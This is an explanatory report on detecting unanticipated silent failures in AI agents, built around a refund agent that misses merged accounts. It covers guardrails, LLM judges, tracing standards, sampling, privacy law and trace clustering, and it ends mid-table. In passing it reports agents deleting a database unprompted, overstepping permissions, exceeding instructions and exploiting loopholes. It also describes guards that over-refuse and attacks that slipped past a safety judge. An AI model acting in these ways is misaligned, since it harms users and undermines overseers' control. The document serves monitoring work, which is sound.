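Partway through the study of the personal assistant, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents. For each one, Wu asked whether the automatic checks in place beforehand could have caught it and, if not, why not. Wu also asked whether the checks that the operators added afterwards now block the same kind of failure.

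The earlier checks could not have fully prevented any of the 15 kinds of failure, though they could have given a partial warning in two cases. The later checks give at least half protection against 13. In 12 of the 15 cases, Wu attributed the miss to a dimension that no check had considered. In the case of the reserved file name that muted the assistant for 13 hours, the dimension was whether the agent may write to a file with that name. Tightening tests of syntax or response times would never have led anyone to check this.

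The zero is not very informative because, as with the unit tests, Wu's collection leaves out any failures the checks prevented. The 12 is more informative because it separates questions nobody had asked from questions asked badly. But it depends on the judgement of the people who ran the system, and after an incident they could easily describe almost any miss as a new dimension. The checks also dealt mainly with configuration and deployment, and few were guardrails on the model's behaviour.

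Wu concludes that audits are "regression engines, not prediction engines". Li and colleagues found the same contrast under more controlled conditions. When the documentation gave only an example of the permitted values, agents chose a wrong value in all 88 attempts. After the researchers put the full list in the schema, that fell to 0 of 89.

A check written after one incident can cover causes nobody has seen yet if it targets what spread or hid the fault. Wu observes that faults have unlimited triggers, but the mechanisms that amplify or conceal them are finite and part of the system's design.

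### Refusing whatever nobody has approved

Unlike a guard that tries to recognise bad cases, an allowlist names the approved actions and refuses everything else, so its author doesn't have to imagine what might go wrong. If the author leaves out a safe action, the allowlist only blocks some useful work, whereas a list of forbidden actions lets through any harmful action it omits. Anthropic says of its own list of dangerous permission settings that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

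Restrictive guardrails sometimes only modestly reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cites CaMeL, a design in which only the trusted request, and nothing the agent reads later, determines what the agent does. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% with no defence. But over-refusal can also make an agent useless. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), one guard refused 89% of cases in one test and 95% in another, and the agent's success rate fell to about 1%.

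People also loosen rules that get in their way. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users had written their own rules to allow shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run.

A list of approved actions doesn't catch the merged-account failure, because the run contains only approved actions. The shop could apply the same idea to outcomes by letting the agent grant refunds on its own but holding every refusal for a person to check. Someone who had never heard of merged accounts could write that rule, and it would stop all 30 false replies a day. The staff would need another way to search, such as by the customer's name, or they would get the same empty list. If the agent refuses 1,000 of its 10,000 daily requests and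 each takes two minutes to check, the checks would take 33 hours of staff time a day.

### Limiting the damage

Other guardrails limit how much harm an action can do, without judging whether the action is right. A spending cap, read-only access or a delay before a deletion becomes final works the same way whether a bug, a confused model or an attacker caused the action. The block on refunds above the purchase price protects the shop from overpaying for any reason, including ones nobody has thought of. Reversibility also limits harm. Claude Code's judge can skip edits inside a project because version control keeps the earlier versions and lets the user review the changes.

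These limits take work to maintain. Sandboxing isolates an agent's tools from the rest of the computer. Anthropic calls it safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability has to be configured and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Limits also have to actually be in place. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were supposed to run without internet access, but it was available.

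Limits on harm don't help with merged accounts, because the agent spends nothing, deletes nothing and changes no record. The customer is harmed by not getting a refund they are owed, and a limit on actions can't prevent an omission.

Guards that assess individual actions share this weakness. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents whose work had passed its functional tests. With one model, another language model judged that 56.9% of runs left out a step that security required and 30.0% included a forbidden action. One agent, for example, added a "remember me" feature to a website without making the server reject expired sessions. On a separate benchmark with labels that engineers had checked, the best of 14 existing models found only 49% of the missing steps.

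### Giving a judge broad principles

A judge may do better than its list of rules if it also has principles, because principles can apply to actions that no rule mentions. For example, Claude Code's judge has instructions to assess what an action does, whatever its wording, and to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

There is some evidence that strengthening a guardrail against known attacks can also help it catch unfamiliar ones. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the judge, and Anthropic strengthened the judge against them. On a second set, which Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The judge also compares well with people. In a study with 1,053 paid testers,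 a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request partway through each session. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the judge blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and all of these cases involved dangerous actions, which the judge is designed to find. Even so, in an earlier evaluation the judge missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, though it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

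Of the guardrails here that need no extra staff time, a judge with broad principles has the best chance of catching the merged-account failure, provided it receives the tool results. People who ask for a refund have usually bought something, so a judge looking for answers that don't fit the customer's story might question the empty list. It could not be sure, because some customers will have bought from a different shop, and without the account history their runs look the same as those of customers with merged accounts. Li and colleagues suggest a more specific principle, that an empty result from a filtered search is not evidence that nothing exists, but a team that had thought to write that down would already have been close to anticipating the failure.

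### Acting before the harm

Guardrails can stop a failure the first time it happens, which reviewing traces cannot do, so even a guardrail that misses many failures is worth having for irreversible actions. *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted*, from the security company research group Zenity Labs, mentions an agent that deleted the entire database of a company called PocketOS during a routine task, with no attacker involved. Reading the trace might explain the deletion but would not bring back the data. Anthropic reports that its judge stopped Claude from shutting down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and from making deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. Guardrails also catch some ordinary mistakes. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a check at the moment of execution rescued 19.9% of the runs that would otherwise have failed,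 with a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

Merged accounts cause a different kind of harm, which is small for each customer, recurs every day and can be reversed for a while. If the shop finds the problem after ten days, about 300 customers have had a false answer. The shop can still write to them and pay them, as long as its records show who they were. It can also add a guardrail that checks the history of account mergers whenever a lookup finds nothing, then searches again under the number that was kept. This guardrail would protect the next customer before any harm occurs, but the shop had no particular reason to write it until someone found the failure.

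## What must be recorded so that an unexpected failure can be found later?

If an angry customer leads one of the shop's engineers to a merged-account run, the engineer has to work from whatever the shop recorded at the time. The people who chose what to record didn't know about the problem, so they couldn't have collected evidence specifically for it, but they could have recorded enough about every run for someone to investigate it later.

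### One merged-account run, span by span

Suppose that in October the shop merged customer account 20417733 into account 58120946, which now holds all of that customer's orders. In November the customer asks for a refund, and the agent produces four spans.

| Span | Parent | Time | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Whole run | none | 5.1 s | Unset | Run 88213, agent version 14 |
| 2. Model call | 1 | 1.9 s | Unset | In: the shop's instructions and the customer's message about a kettle. Out: a request to look up orders for 20417733 |
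| 3. Order lookup | 1 | 0.2 s | Unset | Sent: 20417733. Returned: an empty list |
| 4. Model call | 1 | 2.8 s | Unset | In: everything so far, plus the empty list. Out: a polite reply that the account has no orders |
| **Missing from span 3** | | | | **account.merged_into = 58120946** |

If every lookup span carried the attribute in the last row, an engineer could find the cause by comparing the attributes of all the runs with an empty list with those of ordinary runs. A surprising number of the runs with an empty list would have a value for "merged_into".

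Without that attribute, the engineer needs the customer number and a dated history of account mergers to match it against. If the shop strips customer numbers from its traces, or if each merger overwrites the old account record, the engineer can see that many customers get empty lists but not what those customers have in common. If the shop keeps only statuses and durations, the engineer can't even find the runs with empty lists.

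The shop could copy the customer's whole account record into the span, including fields that seem irrelevant. That would capture a merged-account flag even if nobody had thought of merged accounts. The shop would have to copy the record during the run, because the record may have changed by the time someone investigates.

Other failures require different evidence. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical scheduling agent that should confirm a new appointment before cancelling the old one, but cancels first and then finds no free slot. Every call succeeds, so the mistake is visible only in the order of the calls. In the paper's second example, an agent reimburses a sightseeing tour as a conference activity. The calls are in the right order, so an investigator would need the text of the receipt to find the mistake.

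### Whole runs, single calls and messages between agents

Wang and colleagues surveyed 90 studies of agent logs and classified recording methods by which of three places they observe the agent from, what they record and how they capture it.

Recording each run as a whole links its separate operations. Without those links, a lookup and the agent's reply are unrelated entries in two logs, and nobody can search for runs in which an empty lookup result led to a refusal. The run-level record doesn't contain the lookup result itself, so each call must also be recorded with its arguments and results.

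Messages between agents need their own records. Suppose the shop uses one agent to look up orders and another to write to the customer. The second agent receives the note "no orders found" and repeats it to the customer. Its own trace contains neither the lookup nor the empty list it returned, so an engineer who starts from the customer's complaint can't trace the problem to the first agent unless the note includes an identifier that links back to it. Wang and colleagues found that existing methods record local calls well but preserve links between agents less consistently.

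*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a research tool that wraps around an existing group of agents. A developer marks a few points in the code, such as the start of a task, the phases of work and the handoffs. The tool then creates a span for each operation, including one when an agent sends a message and another when a second agent receives it. Both spans identify the sender, the receiver and the message, and the message carries the information needed to link the two spans.

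llmmas-otel stores message content as a short preview and a hash, a fixed-length code computed from the text. Identical texts give the same hash, so an engineer can find every message identical to a known bad one even though the full text isn't stored. The main attributes the paper lists for a tool call cover the tool's name, the call's identity and its arguments, but not its result. With those attributes alone, span 3 would not include the empty list.

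The tool can also introduce faults deliberately, so developers can compare a normal run with a faulty one. It can delay or drop a message, make an agent's tool time out, or return a malformed result. Seyedghorban and colleagues tested it on 30 programming tasks, five times under each condition. In ChatDev, a system of several agents that write software together, a one-second delay to one model call lengthened the whole run by an average of 48 seconds (median 14), and a one-second delay to one message between agents lengthened it by an average of 59 seconds (median 7).

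Part of that difference may be ordinary variation, since agents can take a different path each time they do a task. The medians are also far below the averages, so a minority of very long runs must account for much of the effect. The researchers chose the one-second delay in advance, so the test shows that the traces make its consequences measurable, but not that they would help someone discover an unknown fault. None of the built-in tool faults returns a valid but misleading result, as the order lookup does.

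### Recording inside the harness and at its boundaries

Most of the methods in the survey capture data from inside the harness, through code that runs whenever the agent calls a model or a tool. This code has access to the agent's name, the current step and the reason for the call, but it covers only what the harness exposes. If the agent runs a script that contacts another server, the harness may record the command and its printed output but not the connection.

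The alternative is to intercept activity at a boundary, such as a gateway that all tool calls pass through, the network connection or the operating system. One tool in the survey, AgentSight, observes encrypted model traffic and system activity from outside the application using eBPF, a technique for running small programs in the Linux kernel. OpenTelemetry offers a more general eBPF tool and released its first stable version on 30 October 2026. It can capture calls to several companies' models without any change to the agent's code. It also captures tool calls that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

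Records made at a system boundary, such as a log of network connections, don't rely on the model or the harness to describe events correctly. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, such a log would have listed the real addresses even when the model called those systems simulated. But the log may not show which agent opened a connection or for what task, so someone has to match it to the right run. Wang and colleagues found only a few methods that combine boundary records with records from inside the agent system.

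In the case of the merged accounts, code in the harness and a program watching the network would both record the old customer number and the empty list. Neither would record the merger, because no message in the run mentions it. OpenTelemetry's eBPF tool likewise can't derive attributes specific to an application, so OpenTelemetry's documentation tells developers to add their own instrumentation for them.

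### Reasoning and permissions

Wang and colleagues divide the content of agent logs into five kinds: context, inputs and results, measurements such as time and cost, reasoning, and permissions. Reasoning and permissions are missing most often, because somebody has to expose them deliberately.

In the merged-account run, a recorded line of reasoning such as "the list is empty, so this customer has never bought anything" would show exactly where the agent went wrong. It would still be the model's own explanation, and Anthropic came to regret relying on such explanations in July. Some research tools use another model to infer the missing reasoning from the agent's inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues caution that the original agent never wrote this inferred reasoning, so a team that stores it should keep it separate from the trace.

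The record should include permissions, because a restricted search can look the same as one with no matches. Many databases can limit each user to certain rows. If the refund agent's database account can't read orders from the shop's Irish branch, a search for an Irish customer's orders returns an empty list and no error. To tell this apart from a customer with no orders, an engineer needs to know which account ran the search and which rows it could read.

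There is little evidence about which of these records are worth collecting. Wang, Pei and colleagues recorded messages, tool calls, tool results, errors and snapshots of the system's state in an experiment on 32 short tasks, each repeated three times. All four versions of their setup used the same records, so they could not measure how much the recording contributed.

### What OpenTelemetry's conventions cover

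OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give these records common names, so one program can read traces from many agents. Each attribute has a requirement level, and those at the lowest level, "opt-in", are recorded only if the user turns them on.

OpenTelemetry requires the record of an agent call to include the operation name and the model provider, along with the agent's name, version and conversation identifier when available. It recommends also recording token counts (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), the model that answered and the reason it stopped. Recording the instructions to the model and the message history is opt-in.

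That choice matters a great deal for silent failures. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* includes an example with the result of a weather lookup in the message history, and the shop's empty list would be in the same place. If the shop installed a standard tracing library with its default settings, its traces could have correct names, times and token counts but lack the message history containing the empty list. Some tools also store results on the tool call's span, where Honeycomb documents fields for the parameters and the result. The shop should check a few raw traces to see what its tools record.

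The conventions treat documents that an agent retrieves from a search system similarly. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording the search text and the documents opt-in, and warns that the search text may be sensitive. Even with the option on, a document's record needs only an identifier and a relevance score. If someone edits the shop's refund rules next week, the identifier will lead an investigator to a text the model never read. The shop would also have to store the old text, or at least its version number.

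The conventions are also still changing. The main changes from version 1.37 to 1.41 include new records for evaluations, tool definitions, MCP and retrieval, according to the database company Greptime (2026). In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to their own repository, as OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms. As of 21 August, they were still marked "Development" there and had no official release (Wang, 2026).

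A team can use unfinished conventions but has to plan for old and new records to differ. Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions renamed the field for the model's provider from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name". OpenTelemetry tells existing tracing libraries to keep writing the older form by default, so two programs in the same organization may use different names for the same field. An engineer who searches under only one name can miss records without seeing an error. Storing the version of the conventions with each trace helps avoid this.

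Two programs can use the same standard name for different things. For example, both might record a "result_count" for an order lookup, but one might count the orders before applying a filter and the other afterwards.

### Versions and late outcomes

When a failure starts on a particular day, the first thing to check is what changed that day. That requires a record of which versions of the model, prompt and tools each run used.

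Recording a model's name may not be enough to identify which release ran. A team can request a model by a general name and get whichever release the provider currently serves under it, which is why OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered. Even the second field can miss a fault on the provider's side, since a customer's trace could well have shown the right model name throughout Anthropic's routing error in August 2025.

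The shop can store each version of the full prompt once and record its hash with every run that uses it. The stored text should be what the harness sent to the model, after filling in the customer's details and shortening any old messages. For each tool, the shop needs to record both the description given to the model and the version of the tool's code, because a change to either can alter what the agent does.

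The merged accounts began to fail when the customer database changed, while the model, prompt and lookup versions stayed the same. The shop would therefore also need to log changes to neighbouring systems, with dates, so that an engineer could compare when the first bad runs and the first mergers happened.

The outcome of a run may also lie outside the trace. Run 88213 ended with a polite reply and had succeeded by every measure available at the time. Four days later, the customer could write again, phone, or ask the bank to reverse the payment. Other systems record those events, and nobody can connect them to the run unless both records share an identifier, such as a customer or order number.

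Tracing software normally exports a span when the operation ends, so an outcome that becomes known later needs a separate record that refers to the original run. The trace must still exist when that record arrives. If customers can dispute a payment for 60 days but the shop deletes traces after 30, some disputes, which are among the clearest evidence of failure, will arrive after the trace has been deleted.

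### When an empty record means that nobody could look

In Wu's 60-day backup failure, blocked diagnostic tools returned empty results that looked normal. According to OpenTelemetry's blog (2026), an empty dashboard can likewise mean either that nothing happened or that the system has stopped reporting.

A diagnostic tool should record whether it completed a search as well as what it found. It could report "searched and found nothing", "access denied" or "did not run", and only the first is evidence that there was nothing to find. It could also regularly check for something that should always be there. For example, an operator could place a test file among the backups. If the tool that lists backups can't find that file, its empty results aren't evidence that there are no backups.

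Whole traces can also go missing. On the website of CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, a team that has run agents in production for months advises holding spans in memory and sending them in batches, so that the agent never waits for the tracing system. If that system is unreachable, the team loses records but its agents keep working.

That is a sensible trade for most agents, but the gaps won't be random. A network fault that interrupts the tracing system may also interrupt the agent's tools, and then the shop loses traces from the period it most needs to study. It can at least detect the gap by comparing the number of requests with the number of recorded runs. If the web server received 10,000 refund requests and the trace store holds 9,400 runs, 600 are missing.

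### Which runs to keep

Full traces can take up a lot of space because every model call includes the conversation so far. If a run has 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, storing the full input of every call takes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) tokens, or 2.55 million, although only 100,000 remain once the repeated text is removed. Storing each message once and referring back to it avoids most of this repetition. Many teams still keep the full content of only some runs, which is called sampling.

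The simplest method picks runs at random when they start. Suppose the shop keeps 1% of its runs, each with the same independent chance. The probability of keeping at least one of the 30 merged-account runs in a day is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

and over a week, with 210 such runs, it is

1 − 0.99²¹⁰ ≈ 88%.

So the shop will probably have an example within a week. On average it would have about two among 700 stored runs, and someone would still have to notice them. The sample is much less useful when a particular customer complains, because there is a 99% chance that the shop didn't keep that customer's run. The shop also can't use it to find and pay the 300 people affected over ten days.

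A program that decides at the start of a run whether to keep its trace can't favour runs that later go wrong. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that tracing libraries should supply early for this decision, including the operation, the requested model and the server address. All of these would be the same for a customer with a merged account as for any other.

The shop could instead wait until each run finishes, then store it only if it had an error, a long duration or a high cost. This works well for loops and crashes. The CNCF account describes using similar criteria (loops, high cost and tool errors) to choose which runs people should review. But if the shop used them to choose which runs to store, it would discard every merged-account run, because those runs are short, cheap and free of errors. It would keep only the failures that met criteria someone had set in advance, and guardrails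 have the same weakness.

Keeping all suspicious runs and a random sample of the rest avoids this, provided the shop records how it chose each run. Suppose 200 runs a day have errors, and the shop keeps all of them plus 1% of the other 9,800. It then stores 298 runs a day, two thirds of them with errors, although the true error rate is 2%. To get correct totals, an engineer has to count each randomly chosen run as 100 runs, so the shop should store each run with the probability that it would be kept.

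For the refund agent, it would be better to keep a short record of every run and the full content of a sample. The short record could hold the run's number, the customer's number, the versions, the tools called, how many results each returned, and the fields of the account record. These records would cover all 30 merged-account runs every day, and an engineer could group them by "merged_into" without reading any conversation. The shop could also keep the full content of every run for two weeks before reducing it to a sample, which would give many complaints time to arrive.

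### Redaction, retention and customers who opt out

A record detailed enough for investigating unexpected failures will contain a lot of personal information. Customers tell a refund agent about illnesses, divorces and money problems, and tools may return addresses or passwords. The CNCF account recommends removing sensitive material from tool results before logging them, since people will search these records during investigations.

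But redaction can destroy the evidence. If the shop deletes customer numbers from its traces, it can no longer match runs to the history of mergers. It could instead replace each number with a code that stays the same from run to run. Engineers could then still link a customer's runs, and a few authorised people could recover the number when the shop owes someone money. The code should be a hash made with a secret key, which the shop keeps away from the traces. If the hash used no key, an ordinary computer could quickly hash all 100 million eight-digit numbers and look up the matches.

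Redaction should leave a visible mark. If the software replaces a sensitive list of orders with an empty one, an engineer will later mistake the redaction for the failure.

A short retention period limits how far back anyone can investigate a new question. Anthropic found the January incident in its cybersecurity tests about seven months later, only because it still had the transcript. Under a 30-day limit, the transcript would have been deleted by March. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from keeping personal data longer than their purposes require. The possibility of new questions is a weak purpose on its own. A company has a better case if it names a specific purpose, such as investigating faults and compensating customers, and sets different periods for different data. The shop might keep conversations for two weeks and the short records, with coded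 customer numbers, for a year. If the shop can reverse the code, those records still count as personal data, so it would need to justify keeping them for a year too.

Some business customers don't allow any retention of their data. For them, a team can compute a few facts during the run, such as the number of results and whether the account has merged, or run monitors on the text before discarding it. It can also ask a customer who complains to share the conversation. The first two methods require someone to choose beforehand what to look for, so the team has monitoring but little observability for these customers. If they use the agent in unusual ways, the team may miss failures specific to them, even though it keeps excellent traces of everyone else's runs.

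### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum for some of these records, but only for "high-risk" systems. That legal category includes AI for selecting job applicants and judging people's creditworthiness, but probably not a shop's refund agent.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system may present a risk and monitor it after release. For most systems the article doesn't list required fields, so it leaves open whether a company must store prompts or tool results. Under Articles 19 and 26, companies that supply or use a high-risk system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Anthropic's January incident would have outlasted that six-month minimum by about a month.

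Article 72 also requires suppliers of high-risk systems to have a plan for actively collecting and analysing data on how those systems perform over their whole lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, and sooner in the most serious cases. Because the deadline depends on awareness, a supplier does not have to report a silent failure it never discovers, which makes the monitoring required by Article 72 more important.

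Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties applied from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. The first of the original dates has already passed, so companies should check the current consolidated text of the Act for their deadline.

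## How can a team find kinds of failure it has no name for?

Suppose the shop keeps thorough records, but no complaint from a customer with a merged account has reached an engineer. The engineers then have no reason to search for empty order lists, and have to look through 10,000 runs a day without knowing what they are looking for. They can read some of the runs, use software to group similar ones, or compare two sets of runs and examine the differences.

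### Reading without a checklist

Social scientists have long used grounded theory, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in 1967, to find categories they did not define in advance. Researchers form the categories from the material itself, such as interview transcripts, instead of testing a theory they already hold. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages. In open coding, the researcher reads each document and attaches short descriptive labels, or "codes", to anything meaningful. In axial coding, the researcher links codes from different documents and groups them into broader categories. The work continues until new documents stop changing the categories.

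Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar did much to spread open coding among people who build products on LLMs. According to Lenny's Newsletter, they have taught more than 2,000 engineers and product managers. In *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) ask someone who knows the subject to read varied traces and write free-form notes on anything that went wrong. At the shop, that person might be an experienced customer service worker. For a merged-account run, the note could be: "Says she bought a kettle in May. Agent finds no orders, believes it, doesn't try her name or email." A reviewer with a checklist would probably have passed the run.

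When a run contains several mistakes, Husain and Shankar recommend noting the first, because early errors often cause later ones. To identify it, Jarmak (2026) asks in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* whether the later failure could still have happened in the same way if a given step had been right and everything before it had stayed the same. For example, an agent might plan to change the wrong part of a program, edit it, run the tests in the wrong folder and misread the result. If the plan sent all the later work to the wrong place, Jarmak counts one planning failure. If the trace doesn't contain enough to decide, the reviewer should leave the cause open, as with the merged accounts, where nothing in the trace shows whether the empty list was correct.

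The reviewer then groups the notes and counts how many fall into each group. Jarmak suggests five to ten groups and warns against starting from a ready-made list. An early list for Jarmak's own project omitted the kinds of failure that dominated its traces. Husain and Shankar advise having a person annotate at least 30 traces before looking at an AI agent's suggestions, and consider a varied pool of about 100 traces a useful guide for the whole exercise. Jarmak also starts with about 100 but says that number isn't based on measurement. The evidence for the procedure is one observational study and one practitioner's method, and neither shows in a controlled test that the procedure improves an agent.

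Reading runs suggests what might be wrong, but counts from a small sample are weak evidence. *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of agents that shop on a user's behalf, therefore adds experiments. One researcher read some of the runs without preset categories, then annotated all 200 with a codebook, and a second researcher reviewed the annotations. The team then tested each suspected failure by changing one part of the decision and keeping the rest the same. For instance, they moved a product into a sponsored slot to test whether agents stop searching too early. The shop could test the kettle note by searching for that customer's orders under her name.

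### Why successful runs belong in the sample

Jarmak advises reading apparent successes as well as runs that a check has marked as failures, especially successes where a check didn't run or the agent succeeded only after an unexplained retry. A sample of flagged runs alone contains only failures that the current checks detect. The 30 merged-account runs a day pass all of the shop's checks, so engineers who read only flagged runs would never see one.

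A random sample of 100 runs from one day would usually miss the merged accounts too, so the shop would do better to vary the sample deliberately. Suppose 300 runs a day end with the agent telling a customer that they have no orders, and 30 of these involve merged accounts. If the shop takes 25 of its 100 runs from this group, the chance of including a merged account rises from about 26% to more than 90%. The shop can do this without suspecting merged accounts, as long as it makes sure the sample covers every way a run can end.

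### Standards that change during the reading

A reviewer may well see nothing wrong in the first merged-account run, because some people do write to the wrong shop. The empty lists start to look odd by the time a third customer describes a purchase in detail.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), which Shankar co-wrote, introduced the term "criteria drift" for the way people's standards for good output change as they grade more of it. The researchers watched nine experienced developers use EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's grades into automatic checks. The developers were grading a model that had to pick up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any answer that included an item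 that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted to pass answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. Another developer said "it's hard to know until you see it" when unsure whether an answer should mention Nike if the tweet contained only "#Nike".

The developers therefore needed criteria to grade the outputs but could only discover those criteria by grading. The researchers doubt that more time would have led to fixed standards, because the developers were adapting their standards to what the model produced, so a new model or prompt could start the drift again. The study can't show how long drift lasts, because it observed nine volunteers doing one simple task for about an hour.

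Still, it affects anyone who counts failures. If the shop's reviewer decides at run 60 that a suspicious "no orders" reply is a failure, someone has to recheck the first 59 runs, or the count will be too low. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool from Shankar that updates the list of failures while a person annotates, and checks earlier records for each new pattern. Sticking to the original criteria would avoid the extra work but produce worse grades. One developer in the EvalGen study twice gave a bad grade to an answer that seemed acceptable, to be consistent with earlier grades.

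### How much of the reading a model can do

A model can read far more runs than a person can, but it may group the notes too broadly to reveal a specific problem. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?*, an article on Husain's website, gives the example of users who repeatedly complain about "lag". A model might file these complaints under "performance issues", and the team would miss that many of them are about slow replies. The article recommends annotating 30 to 50 traces by hand before asking a model to propose groups, and then reviewing the groups.

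Lu and colleagues automated the whole method in a system called AutoTraceGT. One model labels each run, another groups the labels, and a third merges new groups into a running list until two rounds in a row add almost nothing. The system found between 73% and 91% of the kinds of failure that human experts had listed for three benchmarks. It also found some that the experts had not listed, such as an agent that announces a change of plan and never makes it.

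These figures depend on another language model's judgment of whether the machine's categories matched the experts'. AutoTraceGT can also mislabel silent failures as successes, because it marks each category as a success or a failure according to how the runs in it ended. If the shop used its own checks to judge the outcome, the category "tells the customer there are no orders" would count as a success.

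### Sorting runs and steps into clusters

Clustering lets a team survey thousands of runs by reading a few from each group. Usually, a model summarises each run in a line or two, and a second model turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near one another. An algorithm then groups nearby embeddings into clusters, a model names each cluster after reading some of its members, and a person inspects the clusters that look odd. The algorithm is often k-means, which starts with k centres, assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

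In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) applied this recipe to a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They put the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category.

Some of Clio's clusters revealed misuse that was not visible in any single conversation. In one, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the requests broke Anthropic's rules individually, but the company investigated and found that the accounts were working together. Clio also revealed errors in the company's safety classifiers, which had been flagging the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* creatures as harmful. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer. The company could not anticipate every risk, so it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations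 in which the model did so.

Clio groups whole conversations, often by the task the user asked for, so it is probably better at finding unexpected uses than unexpected mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues say that it is not useful for identifying rare behaviour and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. To protect privacy, it ordinarily discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, although Anthropic switches this rule off for safety investigations. A company that copied the ordinary mode might discard the cluster containing a new failure.

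*Taxi* groups single steps instead, such as one tool call and its result. This suits agents better, because a long run may contain one strange step among hundreds of ordinary ones, and a summary of the whole run could easily leave it out. In its simplest form, Taxi skips the summaries, computes an embedding for every step and runs k-means. It uses a language model only to name each cluster from a small sample. It can also sort steps by text patterns, or with a decision model that picks from a list of categories without writing any text. The report compares the cost of these methods with that of having an ordinary language model sort every step:

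| How the system assigns a step | Cost per step | Cost of changing the categories | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest cluster of embeddings | Low, paid once | Cheap | All |
| Text pattern | None | Cheap | Only those that match |
| Decision model | Medium | Run the model again | All |
| Ordinary language model | High | Run the model again | All |

The comparison is meant to support the argument that having a language model read every run is too expensive at production scale, but it contains no prices, and the argument is not obviously true of the refund agent. At Clio's 2024 rate, summarising and clustering 10,000 short runs would cost about $5 a day. Reducing this cost matters more for agents that work for hours and for teams that often revise their categories.

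*Taxi* also describes five failures that its users found in production. The one most like the merged accounts began with a cluster of searches that had returned nothing. Another tool was mishandling valid search patterns, so the agent received "no matches found" for searches that should have succeeded. The agent usually tried something else and often completed the task, so the problem wasn't visible in the outcomes, but the cluster revealed it because so many steps had failed in the same way. In another case, a user had told the agent to investigate only one target. Each run looked successful by itself, but a cluster of steps outside that target showed that the agent was systematically exceeding its instructions.

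These short anecdotes show that clustering can find silent failures in live use, but not how often it does. Nobody counted the harmless clusters that the users had to inspect first, or the failures they missed.

### Comparing one set of runs with another

A team with hundreds of clusters needs a way to choose which to read. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, do this by comparing groups of runs, such as those of different models on the same tasks. They argue that bad behaviour is often unevenly distributed, because one model may exploit a loophole that others don't. Their tool highlights actions that are unusually common in one group. It has no definition of bad behaviour, so a person decides whether those actions are a problem.

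Hodoscope has a language model summarise each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The summary omits file names and similar details, so that the same kind of search looks alike in two different programs. The tool turns the summaries into embeddings and flattens these into a two-dimensional map, in which similar actions tend to lie close together. For each group, it then estimates how dense the actions are at every point, by placing a small smooth hill over each action and averaging the hills. Finally, it subtracts:

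Δ(g, p) = f(g, p) − [1 / (K − 1)] × Σ f(h, p)

Here p is a point on the map, g is the group under study, K is the number of groups, and f(g, p) is the estimated density of group g's actions at p. The sum Σ runs over every other group h, so Δ(g, p) is the density of group g minus the average density of the others. Suppose three groups have densities of 0.08, 0.01 and 0.03 at p. The first group's Δ is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06, and the map shows that area in red. Each group's density adds up to 1 over the whole map, so a group doesn't look denser just for being larger.

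The tool can also produce a ranked list of actions for a reviewer. It favours actions that have a high Δ and are far from those already on the list, so that the reviewer doesn't keep reading similar ones.

Zhong and colleagues tested Hodoscope on more than 63,000 actions from three coding benchmarks. They measured how far down the list a reviewer would have to read to reach the first confirmed problem.

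| Benchmark | Groups compared | Problem actions in the group under study | Average position of the first, with Hodoscope | Average position, reading at random |
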